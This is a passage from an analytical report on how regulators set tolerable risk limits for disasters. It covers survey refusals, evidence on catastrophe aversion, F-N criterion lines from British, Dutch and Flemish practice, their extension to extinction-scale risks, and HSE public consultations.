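Refusals have their greatest effect when researchers ask directly for the highest tolerable probability. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people say that no probability of a disaster is tolerable, and the other 490 give answers with a median of 1 in 100,000. The median for the whole group is zero. If researchers exclude the refusals, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000, but only about 245 of the 1,000 people said they would tolerate a probability that high.

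The researchers could instead ask the 510 whether they would tolerate a chance of 1 in 10 million. If 43% agreed, as in the wheat experiment, 219 people would move from zero to 1 in 10 million.

| Treatment of the 510 refusals | Median limit | People who would tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 0 | 1,000 |
| Exclude | 1 in 100,000 | about 245 |
| Ask about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 709 |

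The last line assumes that none of the 490 had given an answer below 1 in 10 million. The median is also unstable when opinion is so evenly divided. If only 490 people had refused to begin with, the median would have been one of the lowest positive answers, and a few very cautious people would have set the limit.

### What refusals mean for a limit

Analysts who exclude refusals regard them as noise. They can point out that nearly every useful technology carries some risk, so a regulator cannot act on a demand for zero risk. Baron and Leshner add that two people with conflicting absolute values can make any decision impossible. These are reasonable grounds for asking people to reconsider, but weaker grounds for deleting their answers. Only about 4% of Frey and Pirscher's respondents said they had guessed or invented their bids, while 21% of protesters under the narrow definition said that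 animal welfare was a moral question that money could not settle. If the excluded people are a majority, the regulator cannot honestly describe the resulting limit as what the public will tolerate.

On another view, refusals express lexical preferences, and researchers should record them as such. A person with a lexical preference for saving lives would always choose the option with the lowest risk of death and consider cost only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values act as if these values had infinite utility, an idea that may not be coherent. One problem is that any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite, so a 1-in-10-million chance of such a loss would be as bad as a 1-in-10 chance. A lexical preference avoids this problem because it can still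 rank the smaller probability as better.

Recording a lexical preference for saving lives does not require setting the risk limit at zero. If closing a reactor would lead to more deaths from coal smoke, a person who always puts lives first should want it to stay open. Someone with an absolute rule against building dangerous plants might still want it closed. A survey that records only "no level is acceptable" cannot distinguish these two people, although they would give a regulator opposite advice.

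A lexical preference for safety, if applied consistently, would also rule out many ordinary activities. Baron and Leshner give the example of crossing a street to collect $1,000, which slightly raises the risk of being hit by a car. They think people who act this way can still be sincere about their stated values, since they may regret failing to live up to them. But the behaviour suggests that few people want every risk to life reduced whatever they must give up.

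Many refusals make more sense as objections to who imposes the risk, who pays and who profits. In the New England survey, 63% of protests were about the method of payment. Many of Frey and Pirscher's respondents disliked paying for single improvements in animal welfare, but said they would pay around €10 for a guarantee that animals were treated well in every respect. In the wheat experiment, the rate of absolute refusal was 30% when the benefits were lower prices and higher profits for American farmers, and 19% when the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The second benefit was also larger, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop was due to who received it.

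On this reading, a regulator should change the terms and ask again before calculating a limit. The new terms might give people living near a plant a vote on whether to build it, a share of its income and full compensation for accidents. If few people then refused, the other answers could support a limit, but only for a plant run on those terms. This approach is much harder to apply to a catastrophe that could kill people everywhere, because nobody can get the consent of everyone at risk or compensate them afterwards.

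## Whether the public wants extra protection against large accidents

The value of preventing a fatality is the same whether the person would have died alone or with 999 others. Some regulators think it should be higher in the second case, because they believe the public finds one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In 1975, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept a large total harm from many small accidents more readily than a smaller total harm from rare, severe ones. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews the experiments and surveys on this belief, most of which contradict it.

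Catastrophe aversion means giving more weight to deaths in one large accident than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents. The opposite preference is called catastrophe acceptance, although people who hold it do not necessarily think that catastrophes are acceptable.

### An exponent for large accidents

The usual formula gives an accident that kills *N* people a weight of *N* to the power α:

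weight = *N*^α

If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. A higher α gives large accidents extra weight, and a lower α gives them less. The table applies the formula to an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limits in the last column are based on the assumption that a regulator would tolerate one single-death accident a year, and they become stricter for larger accidents in proportion to their weight.

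| α | Weight of the accident | Compared with 1,000 separate deaths | Tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | about 330 | a third as bad | once in 330 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | equally bad | once in 1,000 years |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 | four times as bad | once in 4,000 years |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as bad | once in a million years |

Small changes in α therefore change the limit greatly. Engineers in effect choose α when they decide how steeply a limit line should fall on an F-N graph.

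### What rail passengers said

London Underground had a practical reason to find out what its passengers thought about large accidents. A fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, and accidents that killed ten or more were expected to cause about half of all deaths on the network. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a 1994 study by the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes. The 222 participants discussed safety in small groups but answered the main questions individually. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% disagreed.

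Rheinberger and Treich assume that the 67% who disagreed with the statement thought separate accidents were worse, but people who consider the two equally bad should also disagree. Another question separated these views by asking participants to choose between two safety schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Of the participants, 46% preferred preventing small accidents, 23% preferred preventing large ones, and 31% thought the schemes equally good.

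The researchers then asked those with a preference how many deaths the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two schemes to be equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided this average was misleading. Suppose one person thinks a death in a large accident matters twice as much as one in a small accident, and another thinks it matters half as much. Their views are opposite and equally strong, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a premium for large accidents. Jones-Lee and colleagues now give each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, average the scores for each option, and divide one average by the other. The two views in the example then cancel out, and the London ratio falls to 0.79.

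This ratio may understate how bad participants thought large accidents were. Some doubted that spending could prevent them, because their causes are unique and hard to predict. The researchers had told participants that both schemes would prevent the same number of deaths, but people who didn't believe this would have favoured the small-accident scheme whatever they thought of large accidents.

British Rail assumed that its passengers wanted extra protection. In 1994 it began to value preventing a death at £2 million if the danger affected many people who had little control over it, 2.8 times the figure it used for cases such as single deaths on platforms. The multiplier came from people with long experience of safety decisions, and it also covered dread, blame and other factors. But when researchers asked 130 members of the public in 1998, only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents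 was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. The proportion was still only 23% in a follow-up study of 150 people in 2000, after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had killed 31 people. The rail industry abandoned its higher value for large accidents in 2003.

Larger surveys in 2006 gave similar results. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two, one face to face with 1,033 people and one online with 1,957. Respondents compared safety programmes that would each prevent ten deaths. They valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-death accident, and for a large tunnel fire the ratio was 1.11. The difference between large and small accidents was not statistically significant. If one collision killed all ten people, a ratio of 1.18 would correspond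 to an α of about 1.07.

Blame affected people's valuations much more than the scale of an accident did. They put only 0.33 times as much value on preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from a platform as on preventing that of a passenger who had behaved responsibly. Jones-Lee and Spackman say the rail industry nevertheless kept a single value for all deaths, apparently because it doubted that it could defend explicit discounts in court.

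### Choosing between gambles

Other researchers have asked people to choose between policies as if they were in charge. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) drew on several such studies in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. In one, several hundred students chose whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

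In *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006) derived a curve for each participant showing how badness rises with the number of deaths. Participants compared two gambles with lives and adjusted the number of deaths in one until both seemed equally bad. Each answer became the starting point for the next comparison, which produced a series of death tolls separated by equal steps in badness. If someone's series ran 0, 100, 250 and 500, the second hundred deaths would matter less to them than the first, so their α would be below 1. Most of the 87 participants had curves of this kind between 0 and 1,000 deaths. All of them had studied or worked in risk or crisis management, so they were not lay people.

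The α of 0.84 in the table comes from *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010). Participants chose between road-safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died, and they gave more weight to frequency. But the options involved only one to six deaths a year, so applying 0.84 to an accident that kills 1,000 people goes far beyond the range in which it was measured.

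Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind, including the London one. By their classification, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Other researchers failed to replicate one of the three findings of aversion. In the original study, 100 of 118 people thought it better to sacrifice one person for certain than to let 100 people each run a 1 in 100 risk of death. When the researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble.

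### Officials who would have to answer for a disaster

In another of the three cases, a 1991 study, Hubert and colleagues questioned 22 senior French public administrators. The officials gave the probability at which an accident that kills 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of one that kills ten. Someone with an α of 1 would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and someone with an α of 2 would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The officials' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion.

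Rheinberger and Treich advise caution, because these officials were responsible for local safety and may have thought about more than the deaths. A large accident can end an official's career, but few people will blame an official for a year of scattered road deaths. Expertise alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the Swedish specialists leaned the other way. In a 2012 study, Carlsson and colleagues asked the Swedish public and a group of public administrators the same questions about traffic accidents. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with single deaths. About 40% of the administrators agreed, another 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

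If regulators are more averse to large accidents than the public is, they cannot justify the extra weight they give these accidents by saying that the public wants it. They might still be right to apply it if they know about effects of large accidents that lay people overlook.

### Why the answers differ

The wording of the question can reverse the result. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme is certain to leave 400 people dead. The other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both have 400 expected deaths, but the second could produce the larger disaster. Even so, 78% of participants chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

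People tend to gamble when they think about losses, partly because each further death affects them less than the one before. A choice between a certain number of deaths and a gamble with the same expected number therefore encourages answers that look like catastrophe acceptance. When James Druckman later described the outcomes as both deaths and lives saved, 43% of participants chose the certain option, compared with 23% when he mentioned only deaths and 68% when he mentioned only lives saved. An α based on any one of these versions would depend heavily on the researcher's wording.

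A preference for fairness can also be mistaken for catastrophe acceptance. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to share out a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If everyone got the same dose, each islander would have a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners got it, they would have a 5% chance and the southerners 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because the number of deaths varies slightly more when the doses are equal. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96, and participants nearly always chose the option they considered fairer, so it seems very unlikely that they were expressing a view about large accidents.

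The third case of catastrophe aversion in the review concerned nuclear power. When Itaoka and colleagues asked people to choose between energy policies, respondents paid attention to how many people a nuclear accident would kill but not to how likely it was. Rheinberger found the opposite tendency among people considering road accidents. Dread of nuclear power may explain the difference, but people who ignore the probability of an accident have not weighed a large, rare one against many small ones.

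Questions that raise blame or disruption probably encourage catastrophe aversion, and the French officials' answers fit this. Yet lay people do not always blame the authorities more for large accidents. Some of Rheinberger's participants said a planner should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as chance events.

Disruption is a better reason for extra protection. Most of the experiments describe an accident only by its deaths, and participants usually consider it in isolation. Someone can think that 300 deaths in one accident are no worse than 300 separate deaths and still want to avoid the evacuation, closed railways and loss of public trust that may follow the accident. Slovic and colleagues argued that no function of the number of deaths can represent these effects, partly because an accident can be a sign of more trouble to come. Such a function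 would give the accident at Three Mile Island a weight of zero, because nobody died immediately.

A regulator could count these effects separately instead of placing a higher value on preventing each death. British rail inspectors did something similar in their guidance on ALARP. Where the risk to individuals was low, they expected operators to spend up to one or two times the benefit of a safety measure, or up to three times if an accident could have wider social consequences. The public could therefore receive extra protection against large accidents even after the industry had adopted a single value for preventing any death.

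### From hundreds of deaths to millions

Most of the studies in the review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, but a few go further. Itaoka and colleagues asked about accidents that killed up to 20,000 people, and Baruch Fischhoff went up to 100,000 in a 1983 experiment. At least 70% of Fischhoff's participants chose the gamble over the certain loss in every version, so catastrophe acceptance can persist when deaths reach the thousands. But even 100,000 deaths would be less than 0.1% of the American population.

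The highest death toll in the review is 200 million, from a problem Cass Sunstein posed in 2007. It compares a 1-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with a 50% chance of 400 deaths and the certainty of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein thought the government should deal with the largest disaster first, but feared that many people would put it last. Rheinberger and Treich classify the result as catastrophe acceptance, but it is hard to be confident in that classification because people who give the 200 million deaths a low priority may be treating a one-in-a-million chance as zero.

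Extrapolating from smaller accidents is no more reliable. An α of 1.2 gives an accident with 1,000 deaths 12 times the weight that an α of 0.84 does, and one with eight billion deaths about 3,700 times the weight. With an α of 0.84, a 1% chance that everyone dies would be only about half as bad as the certain death of 80 million people, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Few people who preferred to prevent small train accidents would expect their answers to support that conclusion.

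No single value of α fits people's judgments about both human extinction and rail accidents. Many of Schubert's British respondents, once reminded of the long-term consequences, thought losing the last 20% of humanity was worse than losing the first 80%. The formula can reproduce this view only if α is above 3.1. At that value, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about two million times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths, and the rail surveys found no such difference.

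An example from the economist Thomas Schelling helps explain why scale matters in some cases and not in others. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a hidden defect that will make it crash. If they fly separately, exactly one will die. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four will. Catastrophe aversion favours separate flights, but Schelling thought the family should fly together, because then nobody is likely to be left grieving for the others. The US president and vice-president, however, travel separately so that a single crash cannot kill both. The right choice depends on both what the survivors would lose and how many people die.

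After an Underground accident that kills 30 people, hospitals still work and trains soon run again. An accident that killed a large part of a country's population could destroy the institutions survivors need to recover, and would probably lead to many further deaths. A regulator therefore has good reason to treat such a disaster as worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. This reason comes from an estimate of the consequences, and the surveys of rail passengers are not evidence for or against it.

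## F-N curves and the limit lines drawn on them

Engineers usually present the risk of large accidents on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit, called a criterion line, across the same graph.

### From a list of accidents to a curve

A hypothetical chemical site has four possible accidents. The table gives their frequencies per million years, so 200 means 1 in 5,000 a year.

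| Accident | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly | British limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 2 | 3,000 | 3,720 | 5,000 |
| Fire | 10 | 500 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Explosion | 50 | 180 | 220 | 200 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

To build the curve, an engineer starts with the deadliest accident and works up the table, adding each frequency to the total. Only the toxic cloud kills 200 people, so the curve's height at 200 deaths is 40. The explosion and the cloud both kill at least 50, so its height there is 180 + 40, or 220. The height stays at 220 down to 11 deaths, because the fire kills only ten. The result is a staircase that descends to the right. Both axes are usually logarithmic, since on ordinary axes the rare, large accidents would be too close to zero to see.

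Adding the curve's heights at 1 death, 2 deaths, 3 deaths and so on gives the expected number of deaths, which here is 28,000 per million years, or 0.028 a year.

Each of the four accidents would meet the British limit on its own, but their combined curve is 10% above the limit at 50 deaths.

### What a criterion line asserts

Most criterion lines have the form

F = C / N^a

where C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a is how steeply the limit falls. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −a. The British limit in the table has a C of 0.01 a year and an a of 1.

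The exponent a has the same effect as the α that gives large accidents extra weight. When a is 1, a site with only one possible accident can have at most C expected deaths a year, whatever the accident's size. When a is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

When deaths are valued in money, a slope of 2 implies very large indirect damage, such as disruption and lost trust. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* assumes a value of 7 million Swiss francs for one death. An accident that kills 1,000 people should then count as 7 billion francs, but a slope of 2 makes it count as 7 trillion, and indirect damage would have to account for the difference. With a slope of 3, the same accident would count as 7,000 trillion francs, although the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage itself instead of using the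 slope to represent it.

### Where the numbers came from

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early limit line in 1967. It restricted how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive iodine, and it allowed larger releases less often. The graph showed quantities of iodine instead of deaths, and the line was a safety expert's proposal, not a measurement of public opinion.

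The British limit comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where hazardous industrial plants stood near people's homes. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on chemical safety, traces the original risk study to a public inquiry into whether to withdraw a company's permission to build another refinery there. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which carried out the study, safety improvements then reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

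The figure of 1 in 5,000 was therefore an estimate of the risk left at one place after improvements. Local people had public inquiries and their members of parliament had a debate, but ministers made the judgment, and the plants already existed. This is a form of revealed preference, with the usual weakness that people can live with a risk without accepting it.

A government advisory committee later used Canvey Island to set a limit line for the transport of dangerous substances. The line passes through 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and its slope of 1 gives no extra weight to large accidents. HSE also based the limit in its 2001 policy statement on Canvey, but applied the 1 in 5,000 to accidents that kill 50 or more. With a slope of 1, HSE's limit is ten times stricter than the committee's.

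The 2001 statement gave only this one point, which is not enough to determine a line. If a is 1, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. If a is 2, C is 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5. HSE assumed a slope of 1 in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for its staff and has since withdrawn. COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that companies with their own limits usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's.

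The Dutch and Flemish authorities chose steeper lines, both with a slope of 2, according to *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a study of European practice. The Dutch limit for accidents with ten or more deaths was 1 in 100,000 a year, and the Flemish one was 1 in 10,000. The study gives two practical reasons for a steep slope. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, and it can kill more people than a small community can cope with losing. But the study finds no specific argument for a slope of 2, because nobody can quantify these effects. It suggests that the slope could be 1 up to about three to five deaths and steeper than 2 above 500 to 1,000. Steep slopes are also based on the idea that communities find one large accident harder to accept than several small ones, but most surveys of lay people do not support this idea.

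The four lines differ most for the largest accidents:

| Line | C | a | Limit for 10 or more deaths | Limit for 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British transport study | 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British 50-death limit | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flanders | 0.01 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | 0.001 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

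For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the loosest line permits 100,000 times the frequency that the strictest does. The ALARP rule still applies below the British line, so the British public is not necessarily less safe.

Hong Kong adapted the British criteria for landslides, according to *Landslide Risk Evaluation*, a guideline for Canada by Porter and Morgenstern (2013). They thought Hong Kong's limits might also be appropriate for Canadians, because a landslide risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would raise the average Canadian's yearly risk of death by only about 0.2%. This comparison concerns the risk to one person, so it is little help in deciding where an F-N line should lie or how steep it should be. HSE had also warned that its criteria might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam, and a landslide is more like a burst dam than a chemical plant.

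### Verdicts that conflict

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Whether a curve passes the test depends only on the point where it is highest relative to the line.

The imaginary chemical site shows how this can produce an unreasonable verdict. If its operator cuts the frequency of explosions from 180 to 160 per million years, the curve just meets the British limit and the site passes, with 27,000 expected deaths per million years. Suppose another site has only one possible accident, which kills 50 people and happens 210 times per million years. That site fails, although it has only 10,500 expected deaths per million years.

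The gap can be wider. Høj compares a site with a single possible accident that falls exactly on the line to one whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths. Both are just tolerable, but the second has 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems, which could be two plants. Plant A has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and plant B has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. The limit for each plant is F = 1/N, which allows exactly these frequencies, so both are just tolerable. The limit for the two plants together should then be twice as high, or 2/N:

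| Deaths | Combined frequency | Combined limit | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.11 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 100 or more | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

Together the plants appear well within the limit, although neither has any room to spare. If accidents became 20% more frequent at both plants, each would fail on its own, but the pair would reach only 66% of its limit. A company that owned both could therefore pass by submitting one assessment instead of two. Keeping the limit at 1/N for the pair doesn't solve the problem, because 0.11 is more than 0.1, so two plants that are tolerable separately would be judged intolerable together.

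Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility. This means giving each possible accident a number for how bad it is, multiplying that number by the accident's frequency, and adding up the results. The total for two plants is then always the sum of their separate totals. But somebody has to decide how bad each accident is, which raises the disagreements about catastrophe aversion again.

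HSE partly moved in this direction. After research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, its guidance told inspectors to judge societal risk by expected deaths. The guidance set the upper boundary at 75,000, which appears to mean 0.075 deaths a year, expressed in chances per million. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people would reach that boundary if the accident's expected frequency were about once in 670 years. The original limit for such a site was once in 5,000 years, so the new measure could be 7.5 times looser. However, HSE intended the calculation as a rough indication, not a precise test.

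Defenders of F-N curves value the information they contain. Unlike a single figure for expected deaths, a curve shows whether the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, and it can show an operator which accidents to work on. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (O'Donnell, 2009), written by an HSE official, lists no significant disadvantages of the curves. It mentions "some concern" about Evans and Verlander's objection but refers readers to a 1998 note by I. L. Hirst that considers it. HSE admitted in 2001 that the method had drawbacks, but wrote that "in the absence of much else it has proved a helpful tool".

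This defends the curve well, but the line less well. The objection matters less if crossing the line only leads to closer examination, and British practice was close to this. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the 50-death limit. HSE called such a risk intolerable in its policy statement, but in later guidance it used the phrase "uncomfortably high" and said that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. A regulator who wanted to use the line to refuse a licence would need a better answer to Evans and Verlander.

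### How much one curve covers

An F-N curve also depends on the size of the area it covers, which engineers who assess landslides call the consultation zone. Porter and Morgenstern note that changing the zone's size can change the estimate of societal risk. In Hong Kong, the zone for rock falls is typically a strip 500 metres wide along the base of a slope.

Suppose a town lies below a five-kilometre hillside, and each 500-metre section has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of a landslide that kills ten people. The British line limits such accidents to 1 in 1,000 per year, so each section passes when assessed separately. The whole hillside has a frequency of 1 in 500, twice the limit, so the town fails even though the houses and the hillside are the same. Hungr and Wong asked in 2007 whether F-N plots are objective, and this dependence on boundaries is a good reason for doubt. Using a standard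 zone size makes assessments comparable, but the size is still a convention.

Industrial limits have the same problem. HSE applies its limit to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of one company's chemical units at one location, a whole cross-country pipeline or a railway line. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at the limit, the country should expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years, and nobody asked the public or ministers whether that total would be tolerable.

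The transport committee tried to deal with this by scaling the limit to the size of the industry. It divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplied by the tonnage handled in Britain to get a national limit. But the committee could not decide whether a risk above this limit would be intolerable for the nation or merely deserve closer study.

In 1988 HSE judged how often a whole programme of reactors could have a considerable accident, but by 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, because companies would propose new stations one at a time. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a programme of 20 identical reactors would allow each one a risk of about 1 in 200,000. If each plant has its own limit instead, the total risk can grow as more are built.

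Even within one plant, misjudging what a limit covers can loosen it considerably. Stanley and colleagues point out that a limit for a whole site has to be adapted before an engineer applies it to a single accident. If a site had 20 possible accidents, each with 50 deaths, and each were allowed the full 1 in 5,000, the site's total would be 1 in 250.

Two analysts can also get different curves for the same plant if they use different failure rates or models. In response, the Netherlands required companies to use one particular software package, starting in 2008. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that the Dutch considered it more important for results to be comparable than to be correct in absolute terms. That priority is reasonable for deciding which of two sites is more dangerous, but results that are only comparable cannot show that either site meets an absolute limit.

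### Extending the line to everyone on Earth

The formula for a criterion line has no cutoff at 1,000 deaths. The table extends the British limit on the frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people to a death toll equal to the world population. It does this first with the slope of 1 that HSE's guidance used, then with a slope of 2.

| Deaths | Yearly limit, slope 1 | Yearly limit, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
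| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 8 in 10²¹ |

The two limits for eight billion deaths are only arithmetic, and they differ by a factor of 160 million only because of the choice of slope. Ministers judged the plants on one island, and their judgment contains no information about what risk of human extinction people would tolerate.

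The scope of the limit is just as arbitrary. The British line applies to one industrial activity, but eight billion deaths would affect everyone, whichever activity caused them. If a regulator allowed the whole world the combined risk of 10,000 such activities, the limit with a slope of 1 would rise from 1 in 800 billion a year to 1 in 80 million.

A straight line also doesn't treat extinction as a special case. With a slope of 1, the limit for a disaster that kills 80% of humanity is 1 in 640 billion. This is too close to the limit for extinction to satisfy people who find extinction uniquely bad.

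In the sample graph in Porter and Morgenstern's guideline, accidents with more than 1,000 deaths and very low frequencies fall in a separate region marked for "intense scrutiny". The graph alone does not determine whether a risk in that region is acceptable.

No estimate could show that an activity met either of the limits for extinction. The first possible source of evidence is experience. If an event has not happened in T years and its yearly probability is constant, a statistician can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/T. Showing that it is below 1 in 800 billion would take 2.4 trillion years without the event, over 170 times the age of the universe. Even a record that long would be misleading, because nobody could observe a record that included human extinction.

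Engineers can calculate much smaller probabilities than experience can confirm, but the results are only as reliable as their models. Even for reactors, which engineers had studied for decades, HSE gave a tenfold range in 1988. It put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year but, to allow for things it could not quantify, said only that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

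For extinction, the chance of a mistake in the analysis would matter far more than the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate a yearly risk of 1 in a trillion, which is within the limit for a slope of 1. If there is a 1-in-a-million chance that they have missed something, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the possible mistake alone contributes a risk of 1 in a billion, which is 800 times the limit. To meet the limit, the engineers would have to be almost certain that they had overlooked nothing, and they could not establish that by calculation.

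Ordinary industrial assessments already face this problem. Dutch guidelines used 1 in 100 million a year as the lowest accident frequency to consider when calculating how far harm might reach, and the Dutch criterion line falls below that frequency at about 316 deaths. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* observes that sites usually exceed such limits in the middle of their curves, so the far end of the line rarely affects whether a site passes. For a technology whose main danger is a global catastrophe, the far end would decide the result. A regulator who strictly enforced the extended line would have to refuse any activity that could conceivably cause extinction, because no applicant could prove that the risk was low enough.

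## Public consultations on official tolerability limits

Ministers accepted the risk at Canvey Island after a debate in Parliament. When a limit will apply to a whole industry, regulators often also ask for public comments. Officials publish a draft limit alongside everyday risks for comparison, invite anyone to comment by a deadline, and then revise the draft. They can then say that the public had a chance to object, but whether they can say that the public tolerates the risk depends on who replied and what the officials asked.

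### Twenty-four comments on nuclear risk

In the Sizewell B report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended consultation as well as guidelines. As a first step, he wanted regulators to publish a document so that the public, experts and Parliament could give their opinions. HSE recalled in 1992 that many experts had doubted the value of such openness. Some thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people. Others thought that people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother them.

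HSE published its document on 4 February 1988 to contribute to public discussion, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The document compared nuclear risks with more familiar ones. In the 1992 edition, the familiar risks ranged from a 1 in 10 million chance per year of being killed by lightning to a 1 in 100 chance per year of death for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend.

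Comments were due by 6 May. In late July, the energy secretary told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had commented (Hansard). By then the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, had concluded that the proposed risks should be tolerable for the planned reactors, provided that strict regulation continued. In support, the minister cited the opinion of the Commission's advisory committee on nuclear safety rather than any of the 24 responses.

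Michael Barnes, a lawyer, then examined the document closely at the inquiry into one power station, Hinkley Point. He was the clearest outside influence on its numbers. The 1992 edition kept the general limit of 1 in 10,000 a year but adopted his stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations.

### Extending the limits to other industries

HSE applied the nuclear framework more widely in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It published a discussion draft in May 1999 and received over 150 responses, many of which combined the views of several interested parties. In the final version of 2001, HSE reported that most comments were favourable. It said that respondents had accepted the framework as universally applicable and had identified no area where the tolerability criteria "would create difficulties".

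The changes HSE listed were clarifications, and it mentioned no change to the limits. Many companies had said they would like to copy its approach, so HSE stressed that the document explained the regulator's own decisions and did not tell companies what to do. It also corrected the impression that it was moving away from assessing risks, and said more about the role of good practice.

A company has difficulty with a limit that it cannot meet, or cannot tell whether it meets, but not with one that is too loose. The favourable response is therefore good evidence that industry could work with 1 in 10,000, but weak evidence that people living near the plants would tolerate it.

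### Asking society to decide about large accidents

In 2007, HSE consulted on the societal risk around chemical plants and other non-nuclear major hazard sites. HSE's deputy chief executive, Justin McCracken, said in *Views sought on societal risk* (2007) that "ultimately it is for society as a whole to decide" what level of risk is acceptable around these sites.

HSE sent about 6,000 email notifications, and almost 5,000 people downloaded the document in three months. According to HSE's summary of the results, *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, 94 replied. They included 18 local authorities, 17 employers, 12 industry associations and five trade unions, but only eight that HSE classed as members of the public. The true number may be somewhat higher, because at least 16 people replied under their own names with no organisation attached, though some of them may have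 been professionals in the field.

None of the 12 questions asked how often an accident of a given size would be tolerable. The first asked what factors should count in deciding what was unacceptable. A third of respondents wanted a robust and transparent method of calculation, 24% stressed the social and economic benefits of the sites and of new development around them, and 23% mentioned the number of people who could be harmed. Of the 76 who answered a question about whether to use societal risk in controlling the sites, 97% said yes. Some also wanted greater official clarity about what level was acceptable, a decision HSE had left to society.

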